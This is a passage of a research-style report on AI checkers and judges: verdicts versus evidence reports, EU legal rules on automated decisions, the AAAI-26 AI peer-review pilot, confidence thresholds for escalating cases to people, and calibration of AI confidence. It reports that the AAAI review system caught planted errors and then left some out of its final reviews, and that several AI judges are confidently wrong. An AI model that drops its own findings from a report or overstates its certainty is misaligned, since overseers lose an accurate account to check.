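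Those participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six health organisations on 12 simulated emergencies involving injured children. The clinicians had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They made more correct decisions when AI gave them a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The improvement with the summary alone was not significant, but neither was the difference between the two kinds of support, so the experiment gives only weak evidence for adding recommendations. Some clinicians liked having a recommendation to check their own decision against, while others thought it lacked nuance and might bias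 them.

### What a recommendation does to the reader's own threshold

Accuracy may not be the right thing to measure. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) looked at how much evidence people demanded before saying yes. The study showed 290 people sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether a given theme connected some of the words. One group had no help, three saw an AI recommendation in different forms, and the fifth could explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. The AI advice was right 70% of the time.

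To separate skill from caution, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology. If *H* is the share of real themes that someone accepts, *F* the share of false ones, and *Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

skill: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

A threshold of zero favours neither answer, and a positive one means the person tends to say no. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three groups that saw a recommendation had lower thresholds than people who had no help, by 0.19 to 0.34. The group that saw only evidence did not have a significantly different threshold from people who had no help.

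In the compliance case, a checker's verdict would then affect how much proof the officer requires as well as what the officer believes. If the officer is supposed to set that threshold, this is a real drawback, and accuracy figures would not reveal it. The shift is modest. If the threshold fell from 1.16, the study's baseline, to 0.97, someone with a skill of 1 would accept 32% of real themes instead of 25%, and 7% of false ones instead of 5%.

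Two things weaken the result. First, people without help were very reluctant to say yes, so the recommendations moved people towards a neutral threshold. Whether that is a bias or an improvement depends on which error matters more. Second, the evidence group's threshold also fell, by 0.09, which is not clearly different from either zero or the 0.19 fall in the group that saw a bare recommendation. The section "What people do with a verdict and with evidence alone" covers experiments on fact-checking, which is closer to a checker's work than word puzzles are.

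### What the law asks for

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the decision, and demand that a human step in. The article would normally cover an automatic refusal of a housing benefit but not an automatic approval of a code change, which decides nothing about a person.

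It is doubtful that an organisation can avoid Article 22 by having its checker report evidence and a member of staff make the final decision. In the SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice treated a score that lenders drew on strongly as the decision itself. The Court reasoned partly that, if only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant an explanation of its method, and the lender, which did owe one, would usually have been unable to give it.

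A benefits office would probably gain nothing by removing the word "fail" from its checker's reports if its staff then refused every application that the checker reported as having "three serious findings".

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These requirements don't forbid verdicts, and the power to reverse an output implies that the system may issue one. A system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data may announce a match, but two competent people must confirm it separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

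These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not if they materially influence the decision. Like the SCHUFA ruling, this exemption depends much more on an output's effect than on its label. Both laws therefore support giving a person real power over the outcome, but they give little reason to prefer an evidence report to an advisory verdict that the person is free to reject. "When human approval becomes a rubber stamp" discusses whether people use that freedom.

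### A conference that left out the scores

The first full-scale trial of AI reviews without verdicts took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The conference received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to review them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that entered full review also received one review from a system based on OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded. The system reviewed them all in less than a day, at a cost of under a dollar per paper.

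The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its argument, presentation, experiments, mathematical correctness, and significance compared with earlier work. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related papers. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score and no recommendation to accept or reject. It was clearly labelled and appeared beside at least two human reviews. Senior committee members could use all the reviews to decide which papers went on to a second round, where authors could reply to both the AI and human reviews.

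According to AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, the organisers intended the AI review to be factual and left subjective judgements to people. The system was meant only as an aid, and the human committee alone was to make the decisions and take responsibility for them. The organisers also did not allow authors to use it to estimate their chances of acceptance.

Evidence from another conference suggests that leaving out the scores was prudent. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied the 2026 round of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where detection software labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews as AI-written. Among the 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did (0.82 against 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The comparison somewhat favours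 the human scores, because committees may have relied on them when deciding which papers to accept. In a separate test on 60 papers, AI reviewers gave average scores of 6.1 and 7.3, while people had given 4.3. Having a language model rewrite a paper without adding new science raised its AI score by 0.45 points.

Baumann and colleagues argue that current AI systems should not write reviews at all, even without scores, partly because the text is too uniform, which removing the score would not fix. AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did, and the same stock questions appeared for very different papers.

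AAAI surveyed its authors and committee and received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 concerned AI reviews and the rest concerned human reviews. Respondents rated each review on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads in finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They scored worse on the other three: dwelling on minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

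Among committee members, 47% said the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it missed points a human would probably have caught. In the written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Others said the reviews were too long or focused too much on trivial faults, or objected to AI reviews in principle, whatever their quality. The complaint about importance fits the organisers' decision to leave that judgement to people, but it also shows that the reviews made such judgements anyway.

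Only 14% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper, while 56% said it had not. This could mean that people kept their independence or that they ignored useful findings. The pilot had no group of papers whose AI reviews included scores, so it cannot show which explanation is right or how leaving scores out affected the quality of decisions. Responding was also voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented.

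### Choosing the evidence already steers the reader

The main objection to evidence reports is that they are less neutral than they look. Someone who reads a list of six faults and one strength will probably reject the paper, so the system that wrote the list has largely made the decision. Hullman (2026) argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that any system that surfaces, ranks or summarises problems directs reviewers' attention, and that authors will adapt their work to whatever it checks for. In Hullman's view, leaving the decision to a person does not solve this, because if a tool's developers cannot say how much a warning should count, the average reviewer is unlikely to know either.

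The AAAI system sometimes found evidence of an error and then left it out of its final review. Biswas and colleagues planted errors in published papers and checked which ones the system reported. Of 154 errors about a paper's significance, the stage that examined significance caught 82, but the final review mentioned only 69. A reader of the review would have had no way of knowing about the omitted findings.

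A verdict has the same problem because it depends on the same selection of evidence. It also adds a threshold, and a bare verdict would give the reader no findings to question. An evidence report at least lets the reader check what it includes. Omissions are harder to check, but the designer can help by deciding in advance what the report must cover. A report could have one line for each condition of the rule, like the system that Kim and colleagues built for privacy cases. The checker would then be less free to leave out a condition because it seems unimportant. Developers can also plant facts in test files, as Biswas and colleagues did with errors, and count how many reach the report.

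Setting the order of the findings is harder. Listing them in the order of the rule's conditions avoids emphasizing any one of them, and this works well for a rule with five conditions. For a research paper or a large program, it can bury one serious fault under 30 trivial ones, which many of AAAI's respondents complained about. Somebody then has to decide what counts as serious. The people responsible for the outcome keep some control over how the report influences them if they set that ranking, but if the model sets it, the model is again deciding part of the verdict.

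Hullman would require developers to state what each signal is supposed to indicate, which decision it should inform, and when it misleads. For example, a check might rerun a study's analysis in many slightly different ways and report how often the result holds. Someone chooses which variations to run, and they are not a random sample, so a figure of 80% does not mean that the claim is 80% likely to be true, though a reviewer may read it that way. A report that gives the figure should include this warning next to it.

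How useful a finding is also depends on the decision it informs. Hullman used a statistical model of psychology studies to ask what a reviewer gains from knowing whether a result was statistically significant or whether the study replicated. Both facts helped in judging whether the effect was large compared with the noise in the data, but not in judging whether the study had the direction of the effect right. Similarly, proof that the agency's late notice was an honest oversight might matter a great deal to the official setting a fine, but hardly at all to the officer who has to find out what happened in those sixteen months. They may need different reports as well as different thresholds.

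## The case for a verdict only when the checker is confident

Most of the officer's 1,000 files are clearly sound, a few clearly break the rule, and the rest are doubtful. Supporters of selective verdicts would let the checker decide the clear cases and escalate the doubtful ones. Meta's RADAR already works roughly like this. It approves a change only if its model is confident enough, and otherwise calls in a person. The designer has to set the level of confidence required.

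### Two thresholds instead of one

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to decide. The rule compares the expected loss from deciding each case with the expected loss from declining, and it treats all errors as equally harmful. A false pass and a false fail rarely do equal harm, so a checker needs the more general rule for unequal losses derived in Hu's *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011).

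Take the cost of one human review as the unit, and suppose that a false pass costs 50 and a false fail costs 5. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If *p* is the chance that a file breaks the rule, the average costs are:

- 50*p* for passing it
- 5(1 − *p*) for failing it
- 1 for escalating it.

Passing is the cheapest option when 50*p* is less than 1, which means *p* below 0.02. Failing is cheapest when 5(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* above 0.80. The checker should escalate everything in between. With *M* as the cost of a false pass, *W* as the cost of a false fail and *h* as the cost of a review, the rule is

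pass if *p* < *h* / *M*, fail if *p* > 1 − *h* / *W*.

So the checker may fail a file that has a one-in-five chance of being sound, but it may pass a file only if it is at least 98% sure the file is sound. If a false fail also carried a penalty of 50, as it might in a benefits office, the checker would have to be at least 98% sure a file was unsound before failing it.

Escalation is worthwhile only if the burden of a review is low enough. Without a reviewer, the officer would use the single threshold from the previous section, *W* / (*M* + *W*), which is about 9% here. At that threshold, either verdict has an expected loss of about 4.5. If the burden of a review were more than 4.5 on the same scale, no file would be worth escalating.

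In the officer's example, about 0.5% of the files that the checker passes break the rule, so its passes can stand. Of the 83 files it fails, 54% break the rule. That rate is between the two thresholds, so the checker should escalate all 83.

The checker does not need an exact probability for each file, because the rule depends only on which side of each threshold the probability falls (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). With an upper threshold of 0.80, a *p* of 0.88 and a *p* of 0.96 lead to the same verdict. The lower threshold requires more precise estimates, because the checker has to tell a 1% chance of a breach from a 3% chance. If its estimates are inaccurate, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which recommends a separate threshold for each class. The section "Whether AI checkers know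 when they are wrong" covers how good such estimates are.

### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Chow's rule is the special case in which whoever takes over is always right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses 10% of breaches and wrongly fails 5% of sound files. Escalating a file then costs

1 + (50 × 0.10)*p* + (5 × 0.05)(1 − *p*) = 1.25 + 4.75*p*.

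Comparing this with the costs of passing and failing gives new thresholds of 0.028 and 0.38. The lower one barely changes, but the upper one falls by more than half. This is because the reviewer might wrongly pass an escalated file that probably breaks the rule, at a cost of 50. When *p* is 0.6, failing the file costs 2 on average and escalating it costs 4.1.

This changes what the officer should do with the 83 fails. The table gives the total cost of three policies for the 1,000 files:

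| Policy | Reviewer always right | Reviewer sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | 440 | 440 |
| Accept passes, escalate fails | 333 | 568 |
| Have a person read every file | 1,000 | 1,488 |

With the fallible reviewer, letting the fails stand has the lowest cost, even though nearly half of them are wrong. This conclusion depends heavily on the low cost assigned to a false fail. A cost of 5 might be realistic if a company can object to a wrong fail and get it reversed within days, but not if the fail shuts the company down.

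Research on "learning to defer" starts by comparing the model with the person. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, if all errors are equally serious and a review costs nothing, the model should decide when it is at least as likely to be right as the best available expert, and defer otherwise. A checker that is 70% sure should therefore issue the verdict itself if the reviewer would be right only 60% of the time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose reliability changes over time. For example, if a checker already knows a new regulation but an officer is still learning it, the checker should escalate fewer cases to the officer at first than six months later.

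### The price of more coverage

Lowering the confidence threshold lets a checker decide more cases, but it adds the ones the checker is most likely to get wrong. Raising the threshold prevents errors, with diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's result that the number of errors prevented per additional abstention equals the chance of error at which the checker starts to abstain. If a checker abstains whenever its chance of error is above 20%, escalating another 100 files just inside that limit prevents about 20 errors. If it already abstains above 5%, another 100 escalations prevent only about five errors, or one for every 20 reviews.

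These calculations apply to files like those the checker was tested on. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, because the available facts fit more than one answer, or novel, because it differs too much from anything in the training data. Low confidence can reveal an ambiguous case, but the model may be confident and wrong on a novel one.

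A designer can put a separate filter in front of the checker to catch novel cases. RADAR similarly uses fixed rules to exclude some kinds of code before the language model reads them. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate filter has no information about where the model tends to make mistakes, so it works best alongside a confidence threshold.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Many organisations cannot put a number on the cost of an error, but they can set a target, such as no more than 5% of verdicts wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduced a way to guarantee such a target for AI judges, with human preferences as the standard. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply a similar method to factual verdicts. It has four steps:

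1. Set aside cases with known answers, run the checker on them, and record each verdict and its confidence.
2. Choose a confidence threshold and count the verdicts that meet it, along with the errors among them.
3. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest error rate that is still plausible given those counts.
4. Repeat for other thresholds and keep the loosest one whose bound is within the target.

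If *k* of *n* accepted verdicts are wrong, the bound *u* at 95% confidence is the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *u*^*i* (1 − *u*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*.

With no errors, this reduces to (1 − *u*)^*n* = 0.05. Since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05, 59 accepted verdicts without an error are enough to show that at most 5% are wrong. If one is wrong, it takes 93 accepted verdicts, and if two are wrong, 124.

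An invented calibration run with a 5% target might look like this:

| Confidence threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 0.90 | 95 | 1 | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.85 | 130 | 4 | 3.1% | 6.9% |

The method keeps a confidence threshold of 0.90. At 0.85 the observed error rate is still below 5%, but with only 130 cases the true rate could plausibly be almost 7%.

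Jung and colleagues showed why this caution matters. They asked AI judges which of two summaries people would prefer and aimed for 90% agreement with the human majority. When they set the confidence threshold by the observed error rate alone, GPT-4 met the target in 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. A chain of three models, with thresholds set by the upper bound on the error rate, met it in 90.8% of the splits, close to the 90% the method promises. The chain gave a verdict on 55.7% of the pairs.

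The models' own confidence was too high to be much use, so Jung and colleagues instead estimated confidence from agreement among simulated people. They prompted a model up to five times, each time with examples of a different person's past choices, and measured how much the answers agreed. For GPT-4, this roughly halved the gap between confidence and actual agreement with real people.

This kind of guarantee applies to accepted verdicts on average, so a group with a 5% error rate can include some verdicts that are no better than a coin toss. The method as described also counts false passes and false fails together. This would be a serious problem for the compliance officer, because even the clerk who passes every file unread would meet a 5% target. The officer should therefore set a separate, much stricter target for passes. To show that at most 0.5% of passes are wrong, someone would have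 to establish the right answer for 598 passes and find no errors among them.

### Searching for evidence before abstaining

A checker may be uncertain only because it is missing a fact. In the facial-images case at the start of this report, a checker might abstain because the file doesn't show whether the agency gave notice in some other way. Before abstaining, it could search the agency's old web pages for such a notice.

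Badshah and colleagues built a system with this second mode, in which checkers judged whether another model's answers to general-knowledge questions were correct. A checker first judged each answer without outside information. If its confidence was too low, the system searched the web with the original question, added the top three results to the prompt and ran the checker again. The checker abstained if the second verdict didn't meet a separate threshold. One question asked which North African country's flag was just the colour green. The checker at first accepted the answer "Chad", then rejected it after the search returned results about Libya's former flag.

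The experiment used four sets of 2,000 questions, two models to answer them and four small checkers. Half of each set served for calibration and half for testing, over 100 random splits. In every combination, the average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target. Coverage varied far more. These are the results for one checker, Qwen3-8B, judging the answers of another copy of the same model, with a target of at most 20% wrong:

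| Question set | Coverage without search | Coverage with search |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% |

An error rate of 20% would be far too high for most real checking. With a target error rate of 5%, coverage in the main results never exceeded 21% for any checker on any question set, and it was close to zero in more than half of the combinations. Training an add-on to predict when Qwen3-8B was right raised its coverage on PopQA from zero to 71%, but coverage on the other three sets was still 2% or less. Stronger checkers would presumably have higher coverage.

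Much of the gain seems to come from the wording of the second prompt rather than from the evidence. Badshah and colleagues ran a control that used the same prompt but left the space for search results empty. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, coverage at the 20% target rose from 5% to 57% without search results and to 74% with them. Search also made the checker less certain on 14% to 29% of questions, often because the results were only partly relevant or conflicted.

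The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, so calibration must be repeated if the task, the checker or the model whose work it checks changes. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the web searches for two question sets about three months later, many of the top results had changed, but error rates stayed within the target. For the compliance officer, an amended rule or a new industry would be a much bigger change than different search results.

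Another problem is that when many thresholds are tried, some will look safe by luck. A system with two thresholds has a huge number of possible pairs, and the main results do not correct for the search. At a 10% target, the standard correction cuts Qwen3-8B's coverage on TriviaQA from 63% to 1%, and at a 20% target it cuts coverage on Natural Questions from 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues argue that this correction is much too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, and that the achievable coverage is closer to the uncorrected figures. For a single threshold, Jung and colleagues avoid the correction by testing thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with the strictest and loosening it step by step until the bound exceeds the target.

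Finally, when these checkers abstain, the system labels the case for human review, but no person reviewed those cases in the experiment, which measured only the verdicts that the checkers gave. An organisation that adopts the method also needs to know how many of the remaining cases its staff get right.

### Escalating to a stronger model

A case that a cheap checker cannot settle may be easy for a more capable one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. When JEV's confidence was too low, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that cost about 277 times as much per judgement, took over. It judged those cases without seeing JEV's answers.

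The main task was to pick the better of two responses. Li and colleagues chose a confidence threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs, then applied it unchanged to 1,610 others. JEV escalated 31% of those pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of the ones it had judged wrongly. Together the two models were right on 93.4% of pairs, 0.9 percentage points more than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of GPT-6's fee. Adding a weaker model to a stronger one can improve accuracy if the two make different mistakes and the weaker one has low confidence when it is wrong.

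The gain came from the easier of the test's two benchmarks, which supplied 1,340 of the pairs. JEV escalated only 25% of those. The other 270 pairs depended on difficult questions of correctness. JEV escalated 65% of them, and the combination scored 0.7 points below GPT-6, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Li and colleagues then tried two new sets of pairs on which JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. They used 100 labelled pairs from each set to choose new thresholds and tested the system on the remaining 570. The system matched GPT-6's 90.2% accuracy but escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee. With the old threshold of 0.9, it would have escalated 60% and lost half a point of accuracy. When the first checker is weak, a well-chosen threshold preserves accuracy but loses most of the savings.

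Every escalated case in this system went to another model, and Li and colleagues list a final human review among the designs they did not test. The results therefore support using a cheap checker in front of an expensive one, but they do not show that people would do as well with the same cases. A second model also can't correct an error that both models make. On one benchmark of 350 pairs, GPT-6 was wrong on 15 of the 75 that JEV got wrong. Errors that JEV makes confidently never reach the second model. On 200 general responses with no reference text to check against, JEV agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time, though its average confidence was 0.91.

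An escalation rate of 74% is tolerable when a model does the extra work. If the officer had to read the 740 escalated files in 40 hours, each file would get about 3.2 minutes, compared with 2.4 minutes if the officer read all 1,000.

### A queue of hard cases

Critics of selective checking object that it leaves people with the hardest cases. Some evidence suggests that the escalated cases are harder for everyone. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair in a sample. On pairs where the AI judges had given a verdict, an average of 90% of people sided with the majority, compared with 82% on pairs where the judges had abstained. In experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 was right on 94.4% of cases where JEV's confidence was at least 90%, and on 75% of the others.

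A reviewer's error rate on ordinary files therefore understates their error rate on escalated ones. If the reviewer in the cost example misses 30% of the breaches in the queue instead of 10%, the best thresholds become 0.035 and 0.19, so the checker should fail many files it would otherwise have escalated. An organisation that sets its thresholds from reviewers' record on ordinary files will send people cases that they handle worse than the checker does. "What people do with a verdict and with evidence alone" covers how accurate people are on such cases.

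The objection is strongest against systems that escalate a case merely because it is hard. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) recommends deferring only when a case is uncertain in a way that favours the expert. An officer has a clear advantage over the checker if the file lacks a document the officer could get with one phone call, or if the answer depends on how the regulator treated a similar company last year, but not if a scanned date is illegible to both.

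The checker can also help people with the hard cases. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), which covers online content moderation, describes a division of labour in which a model handles the easy cases automatically. When a case depends on values, cultural context or unclear intent, the model gives the moderator reasons and points out the relevant policy clauses. A compliance checker could likewise attach an evidence report to each file it escalates, so the officer doesn't have to start from nothing. If escalation stays rare, people also have more time for each case.

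Another design has people review easy cases as well as hard ones. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), a model and a person independently label each conversation in a sample. If they agree, the label stands. If they disagree, a more skilled reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the model's reasoning. Because the first reviewers never see the model's label, it cannot sway them. The design also catches some confident errors that a threshold would let through. But a person has to read every conversation in the sample, so it suits an audit of a few hundred files better than the daily work of a busy office.

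Some escalated files will be too hard for both the checker and the officer to decide because the rule itself is vague. If 40 of the officer's 83 files depend on whether a safeguard is "adequate", the officer would do better to define the term once and add the definition to the checker's instructions. The checker may then be able to decide most of those files itself.

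## Whether AI checkers know when they are wrong

Selective checking works only if a checker tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If it is equally confident in every verdict, the officer would do no better than picking files at random. If it is more confident in its wrong verdicts than in its correct ones, the officer will spend the 40 hours reviewing correct verdicts while the wrong ones take effect.

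### Measuring confidence

Suppose the officer audits 20 of the checker's verdicts and finds that 13 are right:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 75% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The checker is overconfident by 15 points in one group and by 25 in the other. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

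ECE = ½ × |0.95 − 0.80| + ½ × |0.75 − 0.50| = 0.20.

A different statistic, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. If the officer picks one right and one wrong verdict at random, AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. The 13 right and 7 wrong verdicts form 91 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 40 pairs and ties in 41, so AUROC is 60.5 / 91, or 0.66. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means confidence separates right from wrong no better than chance. Below 0.5, the checker tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

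A checker can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the officer relabels every 95% as 80% and every 75% as 50%, ECE falls to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.66 because the order of the verdicts hasn't changed. A checker that gave 65% for all 20 verdicts would also have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding what to escalate. The cost rule in the previous section requires good calibration because its thresholds of 0.02 and 0.80 are probabilities, whereas a designer who sets the threshold from labelled cases only needs confidence scores that rank the verdicts well.

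### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model calculates a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that it might write next. The confidence figure that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave to "pass" or "fail" when it wrote the verdict. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) tested this figure on GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, which had to return its verdicts in a fixed data format, as automated systems usually require. At least 99.4% of the probabilities were above 0.999. On three open Qwen models, the probability tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones, with AUROC between 0.32 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance.

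Qi and colleagues explain that the probability a model assigns to its verdict reflects how naturally the word follows from the text before it, not how well the evidence supports it. Once a model has written an analysis that leads to "fail", the word "fail" is almost certain to come next, even if the analysis is mistaken. The probability can still be useful in some cases, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 on one simple check at Indeed, the recruitment company where the researchers work. But many providers don't reveal it, and as of March 2026 Anthropic didn't reveal it for any Claude model.

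A user can instead ask the checker to state its confidence as a percentage. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this on the low-cost model GPT-6 Luna in a pilot for a study of legal questions. When none of the options was correct and the model picked one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91%. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two models built to return probabilities. Discarding every answer with a stated confidence below 90% still removed many of the wrong picks, but a user would need labelled cases to find that threshold.

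Another option is to run the checker several times and count how often it reaches the same verdict, which exposes some uncertainty that a single run doesn't show. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that AI judges' scores varied between runs, in the worst case so much that they were almost arbitrary. But if a checker misreads a rule the same way every time, its verdicts will all agree. Five runs also cost five times as much as one.

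The method that Qi and colleagues propose looks for signs of trouble in the checker's reasoning. The checker lists the claims it has to verify, compares each with the source document, and combines the results into a verdict. A separate program then calculates:

- the share of reasoning steps that point the same way as the verdict
- the share of claims on the majority side, which is lower when the results are mixed
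- the share of quotations that really appear in the source.

It also counts simpler features, such as the length of the reasoning and words like "however" and "unclear". A statistical model fitted to labelled cases turns all of these into one score. On GPT-4.1-mini, the methods had these AUROCs:

| Source of confidence | News summaries | Wikipedia claims | Biomedical claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict word | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
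| Agreement across five runs | 0.65 | 0.58 | not tested |
| Structure of the reasoning | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The five-run method was tested on only 500 of the news summaries. The new method scored 0.67 on those, so its advantage there was mainly that it needed less computation. The new method did less well on the Qwen models, scoring 0.56 to 0.70.

These scores can be useful even though they are far from perfect. One of Indeed's checks is whether AI-written claims about a job seeker match the person's résumé. By sending 17.6% of a newer model's verdicts for human review, the company could catch 71% of the errors and raise accuracy among the remaining verdicts from 83% to 95%.

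It is less clear that the structure of the reasoning is responsible. On Indeed's own data, the simpler features alone did about as well as the full set (0.84 against 0.83), and they did not carry over to other data. Counting steps for and against a verdict is also a problem when one failure is enough for rejection. In an example from the paper, a checker verifies two claims about a candidate, finds that a third is invented and correctly rejects the text. The method gives this verdict only moderate confidence because two of the three claims were true. If a company file meets nine conditions of a rule and clearly breaks the tenth, a correct verdict against it could get a low confidence score for the same reason.

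Errors in which the reasoning and the verdict agree are harder to catch. Of GPT-4.1-mini's errors on the Wikipedia claims, 59% came with reasoning that mostly or entirely supported the wrong verdict. The model that cleared the Korean agency made this kind of mistake. Its reasoning left out the sixteen months before the disclosure, so a search for contradictions would find none.

### Taking a checker to a new kind of case

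A correction for overconfidence in one field may not work in another. If a checker is right 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence, a developer can fit a formula that turns 95% into 80%. But the officer's checker might use a formula fitted to data-protection files when it moves to employment law, where it could be right more or less often than 80% of the time.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether these corrections survive a move. They had AI judges estimate the probability that an answer was correct in eight kinds of task, from school mathematics to computer code. They then fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another, for eight judges and every pair of tasks, which made 448 transfers. The table shows how often the corrected probabilities were worse than the original ones, as measured by the average squared gap between probability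 and outcome:

| Correction | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 cases from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

The paper's abstract makes borrowed corrections look worse than they are by comparing the 34% with the 9%, because the two figures also come from different formulas. Temperature scaling, which moves every probability towards 50% or away from it, transferred fairly well. Platt scaling can also shift all the probabilities up or down, so it can build in how common correct answers were in the old task. This may be why it did more harm in a new one.

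Better judges were at greater risk from corrections fitted on another task. For four somewhat larger models, Platt scaling borrowed in this way did harm in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (since superseded), the only leading commercial model in the study, also got worse on average with a borrowed correction, but improved with one fitted on 16 cases from the task at hand. This is thin evidence about leading models, since the other twelve judges were small.

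A correction that fits one area can fail in another even when the share of sound work is similar in both. Suppose a checker rates half the files as 25% likely to be sound and the other half as 75% likely, and both figures are accurate for data-protection files. Among employment-law files, however, 75% of the first group are sound and only 25% of the second. Half the files are sound in both areas, but every probability is wrong by 50 percentage points for employment law. In the experiments, the difference between tasks in the share of correct answers was at best a weak guide to whether a correction would do harm.

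The officer therefore needs labelled files from the new area, and probably many more than 16. If 5% of files break the rule, 16 files will contain fewer than one breach on average, too few to show much about how confident the checker is when it misses one. Correcting the probabilities also leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot raise the judges' AUROC, which averaged only 0.61 in this study. Better calibration did not always improve decisions. In one test, so many corrected probabilities fell below a fixed threshold that coverage dropped from 74% to 37% and the combined penalty for errors and abstentions rose.

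### Abstaining too little and too much

A checker can also abstain without giving a number, by choosing an option such as "none of these" or "unknown". Demir tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of questions drawn from US court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites an earlier case, with the court's short statement of what that case decided (the holding) removed. The model has to pick the missing holding from five candidates. Demir added "none of these" as a sixth option and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" became the right answer.

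The six generative models, which write text in the usual way, still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions. Demir also tested four models that return only a probability for each option, including JEV, the cheap checker from the previous section. The two errors differed sharply between models:

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
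|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
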